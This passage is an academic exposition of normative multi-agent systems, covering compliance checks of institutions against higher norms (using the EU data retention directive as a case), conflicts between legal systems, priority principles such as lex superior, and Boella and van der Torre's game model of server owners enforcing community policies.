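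A more important discrepancy is that UK law in the model gives a company one month to hand over data that the police request, while the actual regulations set no such deadline. They only require companies to store the data so that they can transmit it "without undue delay", the directive's own phrase. The program concludes that the one-month deadline satisfies the directive. This part of the case study therefore shows how the method would handle a concrete deadline, but not whether UK law complied.

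The model also simplifies who has to store anything. In the run, Ada's call alone creates the duty, whereas under the actual regulations a company had no duties until the Home Secretary's department sent it a written notice.

Checks need repeating because higher rules can change. In April 2014 the court annulled the directive that the UK regulations were written to implement, and some companies then told the government that they no longer had a legal basis for keeping the data. The UK revoked the regulations on 31 July 2014, according to the official text, now headed *The Data Retention (EC Directive) Regulations 2009 (revoked)* (2009).

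The replacement, *The Data Retention Regulations 2014* (2014, vLex copy), changed the fixed retention period to a maximum. A notice to a company must state how long to keep the data, and it must not require more than 12 months. This is an explicit higher-order norm because it prohibits the government from imposing a longer retention duty. It is also concrete enough that a program could check a notice by comparing two numbers, without any constitutive rules about fairness.

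### Running the check

The researchers translate the institutions into an answer set program, which consists of facts and rules. The data retention program, for example, might include a rule that non-consensual processing occurs whenever someone stores Ada's personal data while her consent is not on record. A general-purpose solver then looks for answer sets, each containing every statement that the facts and rules justify and no others. For a complete sequence of events and consistent institutions, there is at most one answer set, and it lists what was true and which norms were met or broken at each moment.

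The solver can also fill in missing events. A designer may leave the whole sequence open up to some length and ask for an answer set that contains at least one breach of a higher norm. Any answer set the solver finds describes a situation in which the lower rules fail, and if none exists, the rules comply in every sequence up to that length. The number of sequences grows quickly with length, reaching a million with ten possible events and six unknown steps.

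The researchers prove that the translation is sound and complete. Soundness means that every answer set matches a course of events that the formal definitions allow, so the solver doesn't report false breaches. Completeness means that every such course of events has a matching answer set, so the solver doesn't miss any. Both guarantees concern the match between the program and the definitions, so neither would have caught the one-month deadline, which the researchers had put into the model themselves.

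Badly drafted institutions can also make the search results misleading. Suppose a rule says that A counts as B only when B does not hold. Once A happens, the rule contradicts itself and the program has no answer set. In a search for breaches, an empty result normally means that the rules comply, so the designer could mistake this error for compliance. The designer should first run the program without requiring a breach and confirm that it returns an answer set for each sequence.

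The size of the program grows exponentially with the depth of nesting in its norms. Because every obligation has an equivalent prohibition, each additional layer of nesting doubles the number of ways to write the same norm, and the program must include rules to recognise them all. A chain of three institutions, like the one in the case study, needs little nesting, but a deep hierarchy in which each level regulates the legislation below it could require a lot of computation to check.

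### Repairing a rule that fails

King and colleagues also use a failed check as a negative example for automatic norm revision. The example pairs a situation with an outcome that the revised institution must not produce there. In the data retention case, the situation is that Ada calls without having consented, and the outcome is that the directive requires something that counts as unfair processing.

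King treats the repair as a problem in inductive logic programming, a technique for learning logical rules from examples. The program searches for rules to add, delete or modify so that the institution complies. It minimizes the changes to stay as close as possible to the designers' original intentions. If it didn't, it could repair any institution by deleting all its rules.

A small change to the text can still have large effects. Limiting the duty to store metadata to users who had consented would remove the directive's breach on unfair processing. This adds one condition, but the directive was meant to help criminal investigations, and criminals could withhold their consent. The change would also leave the other three breaches in place. The program measures closeness to the designers' intentions by how much of their rulebook remains, so someone who knows the purpose of the rules has to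 judge the result.

The designer also has to prevent a program meant to repair the lower institution from changing the higher institution's interpretations. If the program could edit the Charter's constitutive rules, one of the shortest repairs would be to delete the rule that storing metadata counts as storing personal data. The directive would then pass the check on unfair processing, even though its requirements had not changed.

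The same applies to artificial systems. King developed his framework for a project on large networks of environmental sensors with different owners. A minimal upper institution would set abstract rules for data collection, and each owner would write concrete rules for its own sensors. If an owner's rules failed a check, the software would recommend a redesign. The server community could use such a tool to tell the distrustful owner which change to the access rules would satisfy the contract.

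### Who writes the constitutive rules

The program reproduces the European Court of Justice's verdict on the directive, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the researchers wrote the Charter's constitutive rules after the judgment and built their reading of the judgment into them. A British official checking the directive in 2009 would have had to guess these rules, and different guesses would have given different results. According to Pinsent Masons, a European Commission report of April 2011 showed that Germany, Romania and the Czech Republic had each rejected the directive as unconstitutional, while the UK was applying it. The countries disagreed about what the abstract rights required, and the program must be given the answer as an input.

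The method is still useful when people disagree. Two lawyers could each write down their constitutive rules, run the same check and find which rule leads them to different conclusions. They might agree that metadata is personal data and differ only on whether a legal duty to store it can be fair without consent.

Proportionality is harder to model. The court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, but annulled the directive because it interfered with people's rights more than was strictly necessary. One of its objections was that the directive covered practically everybody, including people with no connection to serious crime. Unlike the model's result on unfair processing, the ruling didn't depend on whether a particular user had consented.

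A constitutive rule applies when certain facts hold and others don't. It can't express that a greater threat justifies a longer retention period, or that strict controls on police access partly make up for broad collection. A designer could write a rule under which storing everyone's data for more than a year without judicial oversight counts as disproportionate. But the designer would be doing the balancing in advance, and the rule would give the same answer even in cases where the balance of interests was very different.

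The framework also assumes that shared words mean the same thing at both levels. If the directive's "metadata" included a phone's location and the Charter's rules used the word only for numbers and times, the system would match the two terms anyway. Such mismatches would probably be common in a network of independently owned machines, where each owner writes its own definitions.

Tools that process ordinary language could help with the drafting. In *Evidence-based compliance engineering*, the computer scientist Joris Hulstijn sketches how to combine natural language understanding with automated theorem proving to verify legal objectives. By his standard, an organisation complies only if it can show that the legal requirements hold for every case the law covers. One simulated history of Ada's phone calls falls well short of this standard, though a search over all short sequences comes closer.

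If a language model drafted the constitutive rules and a solver applied them, the proofs of soundness and completeness would cover only the solver. The errors most likely to matter would occur in translating legal prose into formal rules. The experts who modelled the UK regulations made such an error when they added a deadline that the regulations do not contain. To catch it, somebody has to compare the formal rules with the original text.

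## Conflicts between norms from different systems

An agent often has to follow the norms of several systems at once. The server owner who joins two communities must satisfy both contracts, and a firm that trades in two countries must obey both countries' laws. Neither system ranks above the other, so a designer can't check lower rules against higher ones. To find conflicts between such systems, the designer first needs a model of how they affect each other.

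### Linking institutions

Cliffe, De Vos and Padget proposed an early model of this kind in *Specifying and Reasoning About Multiple Institutions*. As in the data retention model, each institution updates its own facts and norms as events occur. One institution can trigger an event in another, or start or end a fact there, but only if the receiving institution has granted it that power. The researchers argue that since agents may choose whether to join an institution, an institution should likewise control who changes its state.

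The power to start or end facts covers ordinary facts, such as "Bob has a loan", but not permissions or obligations. One institution therefore can't directly create an obligation in another. It can only trigger an event or change an ordinary fact there, and the receiving institution's rules determine whether an obligation follows.

In the researchers' example, Bob borrows money under a contract that requires him to repay it before he leaves. If he leaves first, the contract records a violation, but it has no rules about what happens next. The researchers therefore link it to an enforcement institution:

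1. When Bob borrows the money, this counts as submitting the loan contract to the enforcement institution. The institution accepts the contract as valid and gives it the power to report violations.
2. If Bob leaves without paying, the violation in the loan contract triggers a "contract violation" in the enforcement institution.
3. The enforcement institution now has a duty to sanction Bob before the contract dissolves. If it fails, it commits a violation of its own, for bad governance.
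4. When Bob receives a fine, the fine counts as repayment in the loan contract, because the enforcement institution has the power to settle debts there.

The researchers searched the combined model for a sequence of events in which a loan stays unpaid. They found none within the maximum length they set.

Their diagram of the combined model also shows the enforcement institution committing bad governance even when it fines Bob as it should. The fine counts as repayment, repayment dissolves the contract, and dissolution is the deadline for the fine, so the fine and its deadline occur at the same moment. Under these definitions, a duty that is still open when its deadline arrives is breached, even if the required act happens at that moment. The framework behind the data retention case treats this as compliance. The false breach appears only when the two institutions run together.

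### Detecting a conflict

Li (2014), in *Normative Conflict Detection and Resolution in Cooperating Institutions*, describes three ways several institutions can govern the same agents. Coordinated institutions respond to the same events, but each updates only its own facts. Interacting institutions can also change one another. Merged institutions combine all their norms in a single new institution.

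Li, Balke and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting Conflicts in Legal Systems*, define conflict between coordinated systems. They run the same events through each system and compare the results after every step. The systems conflict if a fact that both recognise is true in one and false in the other at the same moment. When only one system recognises an event, the other records an empty event so that the two stay synchronised.

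The researchers test their program on a contract between a British software company and an Italian buyer. The buyer must pay 1,000 euros by a deadline or owe a penalty of 10,000. It pays only 500, which causes 5,000 euros of damage, and the seller demands the full penalty. Article 1384 of the Italian Civil Code allows a judge to reduce a penalty if it is clearly excessive or if the debtor has performed part of the contract. In the example, the judge reduces it to 5,000. The researchers found no such provision in British law. Their program therefore reports two conflicts: compensation of 10,000 euros exists only in the British system, and compensation of 5,000 only in the Italian one.

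This is a difference in outcome, and the buyer still has a choice that breaks no law. The two companies can deal with it in advance by naming a jurisdiction in the contract. Other conflicts can't be settled this way. In *Legal Conflict Detection in Interacting Legal Systems*, Li, Balke and colleagues call a conflict weak if one system permits an act that the other prohibits, and strong if one system requires an act that the other prohibits. In a weak conflict, the agent can comply with both systems by not acting, though it gives up a freedom that one of them grants. In a strong conflict, it must violate one of them.

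Their example is Facebook's Irish subsidiary, which had to follow EU privacy law and, as part of an American group, US surveillance law. EU law allowed companies to export personal data only with adequate protection, while US law required American companies to cooperate with data collection for surveillance. The researchers connect the two systems through a "bridge", a separate set of rules, so that neither system has to refer to the other. When Facebook shares a user's data without consent, the bridge classifies this as "data export" under EU law and "data collection" under US law. Other bridge rules translate the results under each law back into permissions and duties for Facebook, which then conflict.

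The result depends on the model's factual assumption that the US National Security Agency (NSA) can't guarantee acceptable protection. If the researchers had assumed adequate protection, their EU rules would have permitted the export and the conflict over permission would have disappeared. The Irish data protection authority had recently ruled that Facebook's Irish subsidiaries were not breaking EU law by sharing data with the NSA, but the researchers leave that ruling aside.

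Their program also treats a missing permission as a prohibition. If a system recognises an act but its modellers forgot to write a permission for it, the program reports a strong conflict with any system that requires the act. A user who sees a strong conflict should therefore check whether one system really forbids the act that the other requires.

Linked institutions can also contradict each other about a single fact, when one starts it at the moment another ends it. Li treats these cases as a separate kind of conflict. Under the definitions that Cliffe and colleagues use, the fact holds whatever the rank of the institution that starts it, and nothing flags the contradiction.

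These programs need formal rules in which both systems use the same name for the same thing. Statutes aren't written that way, and finding conflicts in their text takes a lot of expert work. *Clash-of-Leges*, by Italiani, Moro and Ragazzi, presents a bilingual dataset for detecting and explaining such conflicts.

Li resolves a conflict by revising the norms as little as possible, using the same learning technique King applies to rules that fail a compliance check. This requires someone with the power to rewrite at least one of the systems. Facebook couldn't rewrite EU privacy law, so an agent in its position needs to know which of the conflicting norms to follow while both remain in force.

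### Rank, date and specificity

Lawyers have three traditional principles for resolving conflicts between norms. The higher-ranking norm prevails under *lex superior*, the later one under *lex posterior*, and the more specific one under *lex specialis*. Markovich's *On the Formal Structure of Rules in Conflict of Laws* traces most legal methods for resolving such conflicts back to Roman law.

Each principle suits a different reason for the conflict. If a legislator has changed its mind, the later norm reflects its current view. If it wrote a general rule without thinking of an unusual case, the specific norm is probably an exception. If a subordinate has exceeded its authority, the higher norm should prevail.

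A program also needs different information to apply each principle. For *lex posterior*, it needs only the norms' dates. For *lex superior*, it needs a ranking of the authorities. For *lex specialis*, it has to compare the norms' conditions. One norm is more specific than another if its condition implies the other's but not the reverse. For example, a rule for members who have crashed a server is more specific than a rule for members. But many pairs can't be compared this way, such as a rule for new members and a rule for members who upload video.

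Suppose the community's contract requires owners to admit all members, and an owner later writes a rule that excludes members who have crashed a server. The owner's rule is later and more specific, so it prevails under two of the principles, while the contract prevails under *lex superior*. Lawyers usually put rank first, because otherwise a subordinate could escape any limit by writing a newer or narrower rule. When a later norm is more general than an earlier one, they usually presume that it leaves the earlier exception in place, but the later legislator may have meant to abolish the exception.

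None of the three principles, which prefer the higher, the later or the more specific law, works well between independent systems. British and Italian laws have no common ranking. If the later law prevailed, either country could win by enacting its law again. A detailed Italian rule is not an exception to a British one, because no single legislator wrote both.

Countries therefore use a different kind of rule, which chooses between whole legal systems rather than individual norms. Markovich describes these as "metarules", and they form the branch of law known as conflict of laws. Metarules can also conflict. Suppose Hungary's metarules refer the inheritance of a house in Hungary to French law, but France's refer it to the law of the place where the house stands. Hungary's rules accept this reference back, so the notary applies Hungarian inheritance law. If each country always followed the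 other's metarules, the case would go back and forth forever.

### Higher norms as defaults

*Lex superior* is based on the assumption that higher norms exist to limit lower authorities. In the electronic contracting framework designed by Henrique Lopes Cardoso and Eugenio Oliveira and described by Fornara and colleagues, higher norms exist to help the contracting parties, so a narrower contract can override norms it inherits. The system determines in each situation whether a higher norm applies.

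A framework agreement might require payment within 30 days, while an order for fresh fish placed under it requires payment within 7 days. If the higher norm is a default, the 7-day term applies to the order. Under *lex superior*, by which the higher norm prevails, the 30-day term applies. The hierarchy and the norms are the same in both cases, so a program can't determine from them alone which norm should apply.

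Defaults also cover matters that the parties forgot. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira point out that when a contract leaves out the consequences of some outcome, self-interested agents may exploit the omission. Their framework also lets people define new types of contract by changing only the norms that differ.

The override is justified because both firms agreed to the 7 days. The server owner's ban lacks this justification, because the owner writes it alone and the user it excludes never consented. Some higher norms must apply even when two firms agree otherwise. Article 1384, for example, would do little for Italian debtors if the penalty they had agreed to always overrode the judge's power to reduce it.

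### Three officers and one window

A designer who makes every norm mandatory and ranks them all still hasn't determined what an agent should do. Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017), in *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*, show this with a well-known puzzle. Corporal O'Reilly has orders from three superiors:

- The captain, who has the lowest rank, doesn't like to be cold and orders the heating on in winter.
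- The major wants to save energy and orders the window shut in winter.
- The colonel, who has the highest rank, doesn't like to be too warm and orders the window open whenever the heating is on.

It is winter, and O'Reilly can't obey all three orders. Each order is written as a condition and a content, as in input/output logic, and three procedures for working out his duties are compared.

**Greedy** applies one order at a time. At each step, it considers the orders whose conditions hold, given the facts and the duties derived so far, and applies the highest-ranking one that causes no contradiction. At first only the major's and captain's conditions hold, since there is no duty yet to have the heating on. Greedy applies the major's order first, so the window should be shut, and then the captain's, so the heating should be on. The colonel's condition now holds, but opening the window would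 contradict the duty to keep it shut. Greedy therefore doesn't apply the colonel's order, and the result is that the heating should be on and the window shut.

**Reduction** starts with a guess about the final set of duties. It selects every order whose condition holds if the guess is right, removes the conditions and applies the orders by rank. If the result matches the guess, the guess is accepted. If the guess is that the heating is on and the window is open, all three conditions hold. The colonel's order requires the window to be open and blocks the major's, and the captain's requires the heating to be on, so the result matches the guess. If the guess is that the heating is on and the window is shut, the same three conditions hold and the result is again an open window, so the guess fails.

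**Optimization** first selects which orders to keep, going from the highest rank to the lowest and keeping each order unless adding it would produce a contradiction. It keeps the colonel's order, which has no effect while nothing requires heating, and the major's, which requires the window to be shut. Adding the captain's order would require the heating to be on and the window to be both open and shut, so Optimization drops that order. The only remaining duty is to keep the window shut.

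| Procedure | Heating | Window | Whose order loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | on | shut | the colonel's |
| Reduction | on | open | the major's |
| Optimization | no duty | shut | the captain's |

The procedures use the same ranking, but each leaves a different officer's order unfulfilled because each applies rank differently. In Greedy, rank determines which currently active order comes first, and an order that becomes active later can't undo the result, even if it comes from the colonel. In Reduction, rank resolves conflicts among all the orders that are active in the final outcome. In Optimization, rank determines which orders to give up when O'Reilly can't follow them all, and he complies with the colonel's order by never creating the situation it applies to.

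The three definitions no longer disagree if "the heating is on" is one of the facts from the start, since all of them then require an open window. This makes Greedy awkward for an agent that keeps recalculating its duties. O'Reilly shuts the window and turns on the heating, as Greedy requires, then runs the procedure again and finds that he should open the window.

A weakness of reduction is that a low-ranking authority in a layered system could use higher norms against its immediate superior. The colonel's order overrides the major's only because the captain has ordered the heating on. A captain who wanted the window open could not overrule the major directly, but could do so indirectly by ordering the heating on. Optimization prevents this in the example, but it can let conflicting orders from superiors cancel a harmless one. Suppose the major's order is removed and, whenever the heating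 is on, a general orders the window shut while the colonel still orders it open. Optimization keeps both of their orders and drops the captain's, so O'Reilly has no duties at all, even though he could have turned on the heating and obeyed the general.

Even a complete ranking of orders doesn't guarantee a single outcome. Suppose there are four orders, from lowest to highest rank: in winter, turn the heating on; in winter, keep it off; if the heating is on, open the window; if the window is open, have the heating on. Reduction accepts two outcomes: the heating is off, or the heating is on and the window is open. In the second outcome, the support is circular, because following each of the two highest orders triggers the other.

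Liao and colleagues also translate the procedures into formal argumentation, which represents reasoning as arguments that attack one another. Each argument is a chain of norms that starts from a fact. In one chain, winter triggers the captain's order to turn on the heating, which in turn triggers the colonel's order to open the window. This chain conflicts with the major's one-step argument for a shut window. Under the weakest-link rule, a chain is as strong as its lowest-ranked norm, so this one loses because of the captain's low rank, as in Greedy. If strength depends on the last norm instead, the colonel's rank makes the chain win, as in Reduction. Optimization needs the weakest-link rule and extra defeats that eliminate arguments containing a dropped norm.

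The researchers prove these matches only for rankings without ties. They want designers to choose a procedure according to the application, and don't claim that any of them is the right logic. Greedy looks like a poor choice for a community that wants its rules to hold regardless of how local authorities combine theirs, since the orders of two subordinates are enough to override the colonel's.

### Systems without a common superior

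O'Reilly knows who outranks whom, but the server owner doesn't when one community requires access for the user and the other bans outsiders. Jiminy, named after Jiminy Cricket, is a moral adviser for artificial agents, meant for disagreements among parties like these. *The Jiminy Advisor* (2018) introduced the proposal, and *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) summarizes it.

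An agent may not have time to consult everyone with a stake in a decision. Jiminy therefore contains a symbolic model of each stakeholder's norms, and an "avatar" for each stakeholder produces arguments from them. To resolve conflicts between these arguments, Jiminy tries three methods in sequence.

First, Jiminy checks whether the relations between the arguments resolve the dilemma. In formal argumentation, a set of arguments is defensible if its members don't attack each other and they counterattack every argument that attacks one of them. In the server case, the arguments for admitting and refusing the user attack each other, so each is defensible and the dilemma remains. But if the owner's records show that the user's membership has expired, this defeats the argument for admission, and the owner can refuse without breaching either contract.

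If the dilemma remains, Jiminy combines the stakeholders' norms. Suppose the second community's rules exempt anyone with a verified identity from the ban on outsiders, and the first community's rules count a membership certificate as verification. The user's exemption then follows from the two sets of rules combined, though not from either alone.

If both methods fail, Jiminy falls back on rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in the given context. For instance, the second community might take precedence during a security incident and the first at other times.

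This order keeps ranking to a minimum, and the chain of arguments may make the decision easier to explain to a person. But the designer's choices still affect the outcome. The designer has to decide who counts as a stakeholder, since a party without an avatar has no arguments in the debate. Someone also has to write down each party's norms in advance, and a community that changes its contract needs a way to update its avatar. Finally, the designer has to choose a standard for accepting arguments. When two arguments attack each other equally, a cautious standard accepts neither, while others return two alternative sets of accepted arguments and leave the choice open.

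Combining norms can also produce a conclusion that depends on an agreement one community never made. The second community may have had passports in mind when it exempted people with verified identities, and might object to another community's certificate. A designer could require each community to state whose certificates it recognises, much as an institution in Cliffe and colleagues' model has to grant the power to change its facts.

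The precedence rules are the hardest part to justify. Two communities that disagree about admitting a user may also disagree about what counts as a security incident and which community's norm should prevail during one. With no authority above them, they have to negotiate the rule or accept whatever the designer wrote.

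## How a local authority decides when a global authority can sanction it

A server owner who belongs to only one community knows that the community's rules rank above its own, but it can still break them because it controls the machine. For example, it can refuse access to the distrusted member, even though the contract obliges it to admit members. Boella and van der Torre treat the owner's decision as a move in a game in which each party compares what it gains by breaking a norm with what it loses if somebody punishes it.

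The players are the user (agent a1), the owner (a2) and the community (a3), and each moves once. The user decides whether to download a file from the server. The owner sees the download and decides whether to treat it as a violation and punish the user. The community then sees how the owner reacted and decides whether that reaction was a violation.

### Working backwards from the community

The user would like to know whether the owner will punish it. That depends on how the owner expects the community to react, so the user has to predict the owner's prediction. Boella and van der Torre call this recursive modelling. In effect, the user goes through the moves in reverse:

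1. For each reaction open to the owner, it works out what the community would do next.
2. It works out which reaction the owner would prefer, given those consequences.
3. It decides whether to download the file, given the owner's likely reaction.

Game theorists call this backward induction. It also works for longer chains of authorities, and it always starts with the one that nobody watches.

The owner acts on what it expects the community to do, and that expectation may be wrong. If the owner mistakenly thinks that the community never checks, the user has to predict how the owner will behave given that mistake. The model therefore gives each agent its own beliefs and goals, plus a representation of the next agent's beliefs and goals, which in turn includes a representation of the agent after that.

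An agent's beliefs include rules about what leads to what, such as "if a hacker downloads a file, the server suffers damage". When two rules clash, a ranking determines which one applies, so a rule for an unusual case can override a general one. The agent assumes that anything the rules don't change stays as it was, unless it observes a change. For example, an owner that last saw a half-empty disk keeps believing the disk is half empty unless it observes disk usage.

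Each agent also has goals and desires, which can depend on the circumstances. It compares two outcomes by looking at which goals each would leave unfulfilled and how highly it ranks those goals, and it uses desires only to break ties. The worked examples use this "selfish" type of agent, while a "respectful" agent would try to fulfil the authority's goals first. The ranking contains no numbers or probabilities, so it can show that an owner cares more about its hard disk than about its membership, but not how much more.

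### Obligations as goals of an authority

Suppose the owner forbids files larger than one gigabyte and suspends users who store them. In the model, the user believes that it is under this obligation when six conditions hold. The first five describe the owner as the user sees it:

1. The owner wants users not to store such files.
2. If a user stores one, the owner wants to count this as a violation.
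3. Other things being equal, the owner would rather not find violations.
4. If the owner counts something as a violation, it wants to suspend the user.
5. Other things being equal, the owner would rather not suspend anyone.
6. The user doesn't want a suspension.

Conditions 3 and 5 keep the owner from punishing at random, because an owner that suspends a well-behaved user frustrates one of its own desires and gains nothing. In the worked examples, these desires rank below the desire to deal with violations, so they don't stop the owner from punishing an offender.

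The definition separates the verdict from the punishment. Boella and van der Torre represent the verdict with a *violation variable*, V12(x), which means that the owner (agent 2) counts the user's (agent 1's) act x as a violation. The owner decides whether V12(x) is true, just as it decides whether to suspend an account. An oversized file on the disk is therefore a violation only if the owner counts it as one.

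The first worked example has two parties. In the server setting, suppose the owner requires users to keep the disk tidy. A user can do this by deleting old files, and although it would rather avoid the effort, it cares more about avoiding a suspension. Deleting the files takes only some time and leaves the owner nothing to punish. If the user keeps them, it can expect a verdict and a suspension, so it deletes them. A user with the opposite priorities would keep the files and accept the suspension.

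The definition of permission follows Bulygin's view that permissions make exceptions to obligations. The owner permits x in circumstances q if it has the goal of not counting x as a violation when q holds. This creates an exception only if the owner ranks this goal above its goal of enforcing the general ban. An owner that announces an exception but cares more about the ban will still punish people who do x when q holds.

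### Rules about what owners enforce

If the community only ordered owners to adopt certain rules, an owner could ban password sharing and then ignore every breach. Boella and van der Torre therefore make global policies refer to enforcement. An owner satisfies a demand to ban password sharing only if it recognises violations and punishes them.

They also give a reason based on evidence. If norms consist of an authority's goals, the community would have to know the owner's goals to check whether the owner has adopted a norm. Nobody can observe those goals, but the community can observe what the owner does, in particular whom it punishes. They appeal to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means explaining something's behaviour as if it had beliefs and goals. Even if the owner's software doesn't represent any goals explicitly, the community can judge it by which accounts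 it suspends.

Since V12(x) is one of the owner's decisions, the community can require, forbid or permit it. The community can also count the owner's verdict as a violation, which is written V23(V12(x)). In the following table, O23 is an obligation that the community imposes on the owner, and P23 is a permission that it gives the owner. Any of these forms can include further conditions, such as that the user is a member.

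| Global policy | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation to oblige | O23(V12(x) if x) | Owners must treat password sharing as a violation. |
| Obligation to permit | O23(not V12(x) if x) | Owners must not treat a member's download as a violation. |
| Permission to permit | P23(not V12(x) if x) | Owners may overlook password sharing within a family. |
| Permission to oblige | P23(V12(x) if x) | Owners may punish downloads during maintenance. |

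The two permissions are exceptions to the two obligations. The third policy lets an owner overlook a shared family password, which would otherwise breach the first policy, and the fourth lets an owner punish downloads during maintenance, which would otherwise breach the second.

A user protected by an obligation to permit access is *entitled* to it. Babak Sadighi Firozabadi and Marek Sergot introduced this term for something stronger than permission. An owner that punishes an entitled user commits a violation itself.

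The nesting can continue upwards. Suppose a federation of communities obliges each community to make its owners ban password sharing. A user shares a password, and the owner does nothing. The federation's norm requires the community to count the owner's inaction as a violation. If the community also does nothing, the federation can count the community's inaction as a violation.

When Boella and van der Torre explain the obligation to oblige in words, they say the owner must recognise the violation and sanction it, but their formal definition includes only the recognition. An owner could log every shared password as a violation, never suspend anyone and still formally meet its duty. The designer can close this gap by adding a second norm that requires the suspension.

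The other gap is that these duties apply only after a user acts. An owner whose users never share passwords never has to show that it would punish sharing. More seriously, an owner can breach a duty to permit downloads only if somebody downloads something. If a ban deters every member from downloading, the owner punishes nobody, so the community finds no violation. King and colleagues' compliance check would catch such a ban because it examines the duties that a rulebook creates. A community that wants its members to feel free to use the servers probably needs both tests.

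### Admitting an ordinary user

In the main worked example, the owner bans downloads and threatens a sanction, while the community entitles the user to download in the present circumstances. The owner ranks its relevant goals as follows:

1. Avoid damage to the server.
2. Avoid a verdict from the community that it has committed a violation.
3. Treat the user's download as a violation.

It also has the goal that the user stays away, and weaker desires not to find violations and not to punish. The community wants to count any punishment of an entitled user as a violation, and ranks this above its own desire not to find violations.

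The user downloads the file. If the owner now punishes it, the community will find against the owner. If the owner lets the download pass, the community has nothing to object to. The owner therefore compares these outcomes:

| Owner's reaction | Community's reaction | Owner's goals left unfulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Let the download pass | none | keep the user away; treat the download as a violation |
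| Punish the user | finds against the owner | keep the user away; avoid a verdict from the community |

The goal of keeping the user away fails in both cases, so it doesn't affect the owner's decision. Of the other two goals, the owner cares more about avoiding the community's verdict. It therefore lets the download pass, even though its own ban still applies and it would have liked to enforce it.

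The user in this example doesn't need to predict any of this, because it wants the file more than it fears the sanction and would download it even if it expected to be punished. The prediction matters for a more timid user that ranks avoiding punishment first. If such a user considers only the owner's ban and wish to enforce it, the user doesn't download the file. If it also considers what the community would do to the owner, it realises that the owner will back down, and downloads the file. An entitlement is therefore more useful to users who understand the owner's position, and a community could help timid users by publicising how it treats owners who punish entitled members.

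### Refusing a hacker

The owner in the original scenario has reason to fear this particular user. Boella and van der Torre represent this by adding a belief that the server suffers damage if a dangerous user downloads a file. They write that an owner who believes the user is a hacker would rather commit what the community considers a violation than let the hacker go unpunished. That seems to fit the ranking, which puts avoiding damage first.

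Their formulas don't produce this result, though. Under the damage rule, the hacker's download leads to damage whatever the owner does afterwards. The owner's most important goal therefore fails whether or not the owner punishes the hacker. The choice then depends on the owner's next goal, avoiding the community's verdict, so the owner should leave the hacker unpunished. Deterrence doesn't help either, because the hacker wants the file more than it fears the sanction.

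The model can be repaired by assuming that treating the request as a violation includes cutting the connection in time, so that damage follows only if the owner lets the download continue. The owner then chooses between damage to its server, if it admits the hacker, and a verdict from the community, if it doesn't. It ranks avoiding damage higher, so it cuts the connection and accepts the verdict. An ordinary user would cause no damage, so the owner still defers to the community. The repaired model therefore gives both intended results with the same ranking, and only the owner's belief about the user differs between the two cases.

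The owner's belief needn't be true. An owner may lock out a member with a clean record after confusing it with somebody else, and a user who doesn't know about the suspicion will wrongly expect to be let in. In the example, the community finds against the owner whether the owner stopped a real attack or made a mistake.

A community that finds this too harsh could add a permission to oblige, under which owners may turn away members who pose a danger. Owners could then protect their machines without losing their good standing. But they would also have a reason to call every unwelcome member dangerous, so the community would need a way to check, such as asking for server logs. Without the permission, the community doesn't have to investigate, but owners must accept a penalty to turn away someone they consider dangerous. The penalty discourages casual excuses but also punishes owners who are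 honestly cautious.

The result also depends on the type of agent. A respectful owner, which puts the community's goals ahead of its own, would admit even the hacker. The community might not want that much obedience from its members, since it also loses a useful server if the attack succeeds.

### Punishing what the local rules permit

The community can also push the owner to punish more. In the last worked example, the owner bans access to a resource but permits it in certain circumstances. Say the resource is an archive of copyrighted films, and the owner makes an exception for teachers. The community, however, obliges owners to treat all access to such archives as a violation.

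The owner's first priority is again to avoid the community's verdict, its second is to honour its own exception for teachers, and its third is to enforce the general ban. If it had only the last two goals, it would let teachers use the archive without punishment. But when a teacher downloads a film, the owner knows that the community will find against it if it does nothing. It therefore treats the download as a violation and punishes the teacher, despite its own permission. The community sees that the owner has done its duty and takes no action.

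The owner's exception remains among the goals that guide its behaviour, so the owner would go back to honouring it as soon as the community dropped its demand or stopped checking. In the story of Rex and his Minister, by contrast, a higher authority's norm makes part of a lower one's norm ineffective.

The outcome is hard on the teacher, who did something that the local authority expressly permitted. In the model, the teacher expects the punishment and wants the film badly enough to accept it. A more cautious teacher who read only the server's rules would not have expected the sanction. Users could avoid this by studying the global policies as well, but it would be simpler for the community to require owners to withdraw any exception that they can't honour. The model has no such requirement, because its global policies concern enforcement and not the published text.

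### Who authorises and who permits

The user's entitlement may depend on a fact that the community knows but the owner can't easily check, such as whether the user is still a member in good standing. But if the community tells a user "you may use this server", it is unclear what that permission means for the owner, who controls the machine.

Computer security specialists usually treat "permission" and "authorization" as synonyms. Boella and van der Torre, in *Permission vs authorization*, argue that this is harmless if one normative system owns all the resources, but causes problems when several systems share them under a global policy, as in a network of computers with different owners. A permission makes an exception to an obligation, and an obligation needs a sanction. Only the owner of a server controls access to it, so only the owner can permit or forbid its use. The community can *authorize*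 a user, but this does not give the user permission.

For the community's authorisation to have an effect on the owner's server, the owner must both delegate the power to authorise and issue a permission that depends on the authorisation, such as "users whom the community has authorised may download files". In the model's notation, the authorisation is the circumstance q in the owner's permission.

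This also explains how entitlement relates to authorization. The community can oblige the owner to issue the conditional permission and honour it. An owner that refuses makes the authorization useless in practice but risks a sanction. The community therefore needs two separate powers, one to declare who is authorized and another to give owners a reason to honour the authorization.

*A community authorization service for group collaboration* (Pearlman, Welch and colleagues, 2002) describes a prototype for scientific computing networks that already divided the work in this way. Resource providers hand over some of the detailed decisions about who may access what, but keep ultimate control of their resources. *Permission and Authorization in Policies for Virtual Communities of Agents* (Boella and van der Torre, 2005) describes three roles based on this division, in which agents consume resources,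 provide them or authorise their use. One agent can have several roles. The server owner, for instance, is a consumer when it uses another member's machine.

*Local vs Global Policies and Centralized vs Decentralized Control in Virtual Communities* (Boella and Van der Torre, 2004) separates two distinctions that people sometimes treat as one. Roughly, whether a policy is global or local depends on how much of the system it covers, and whether control is centralized or decentralized depends on who carries it out. For example, a ban on password sharing covers the whole community, but each owner could enforce it on its own server. An owner could also write a rule that covers only its own machine and leave it to a specialised agent to check the users' credentials.

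Separating policy writing from certificate checking is useful because the arguments for local control don't all support the same arrangement. If the owner needs control because it knows local conditions, it should write the policy, though somebody else can check the certificates. If checking certificates takes too much work, the owner can delegate the checking and keep control of the policy. *Security Policies for Sharing Knowledge in Virtual Communities* (Boella and van der Torre, 2006) combines local and global policies for document sharing, where each provider keeps its own access policy and community policies regulate it.

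### When the predictions fail

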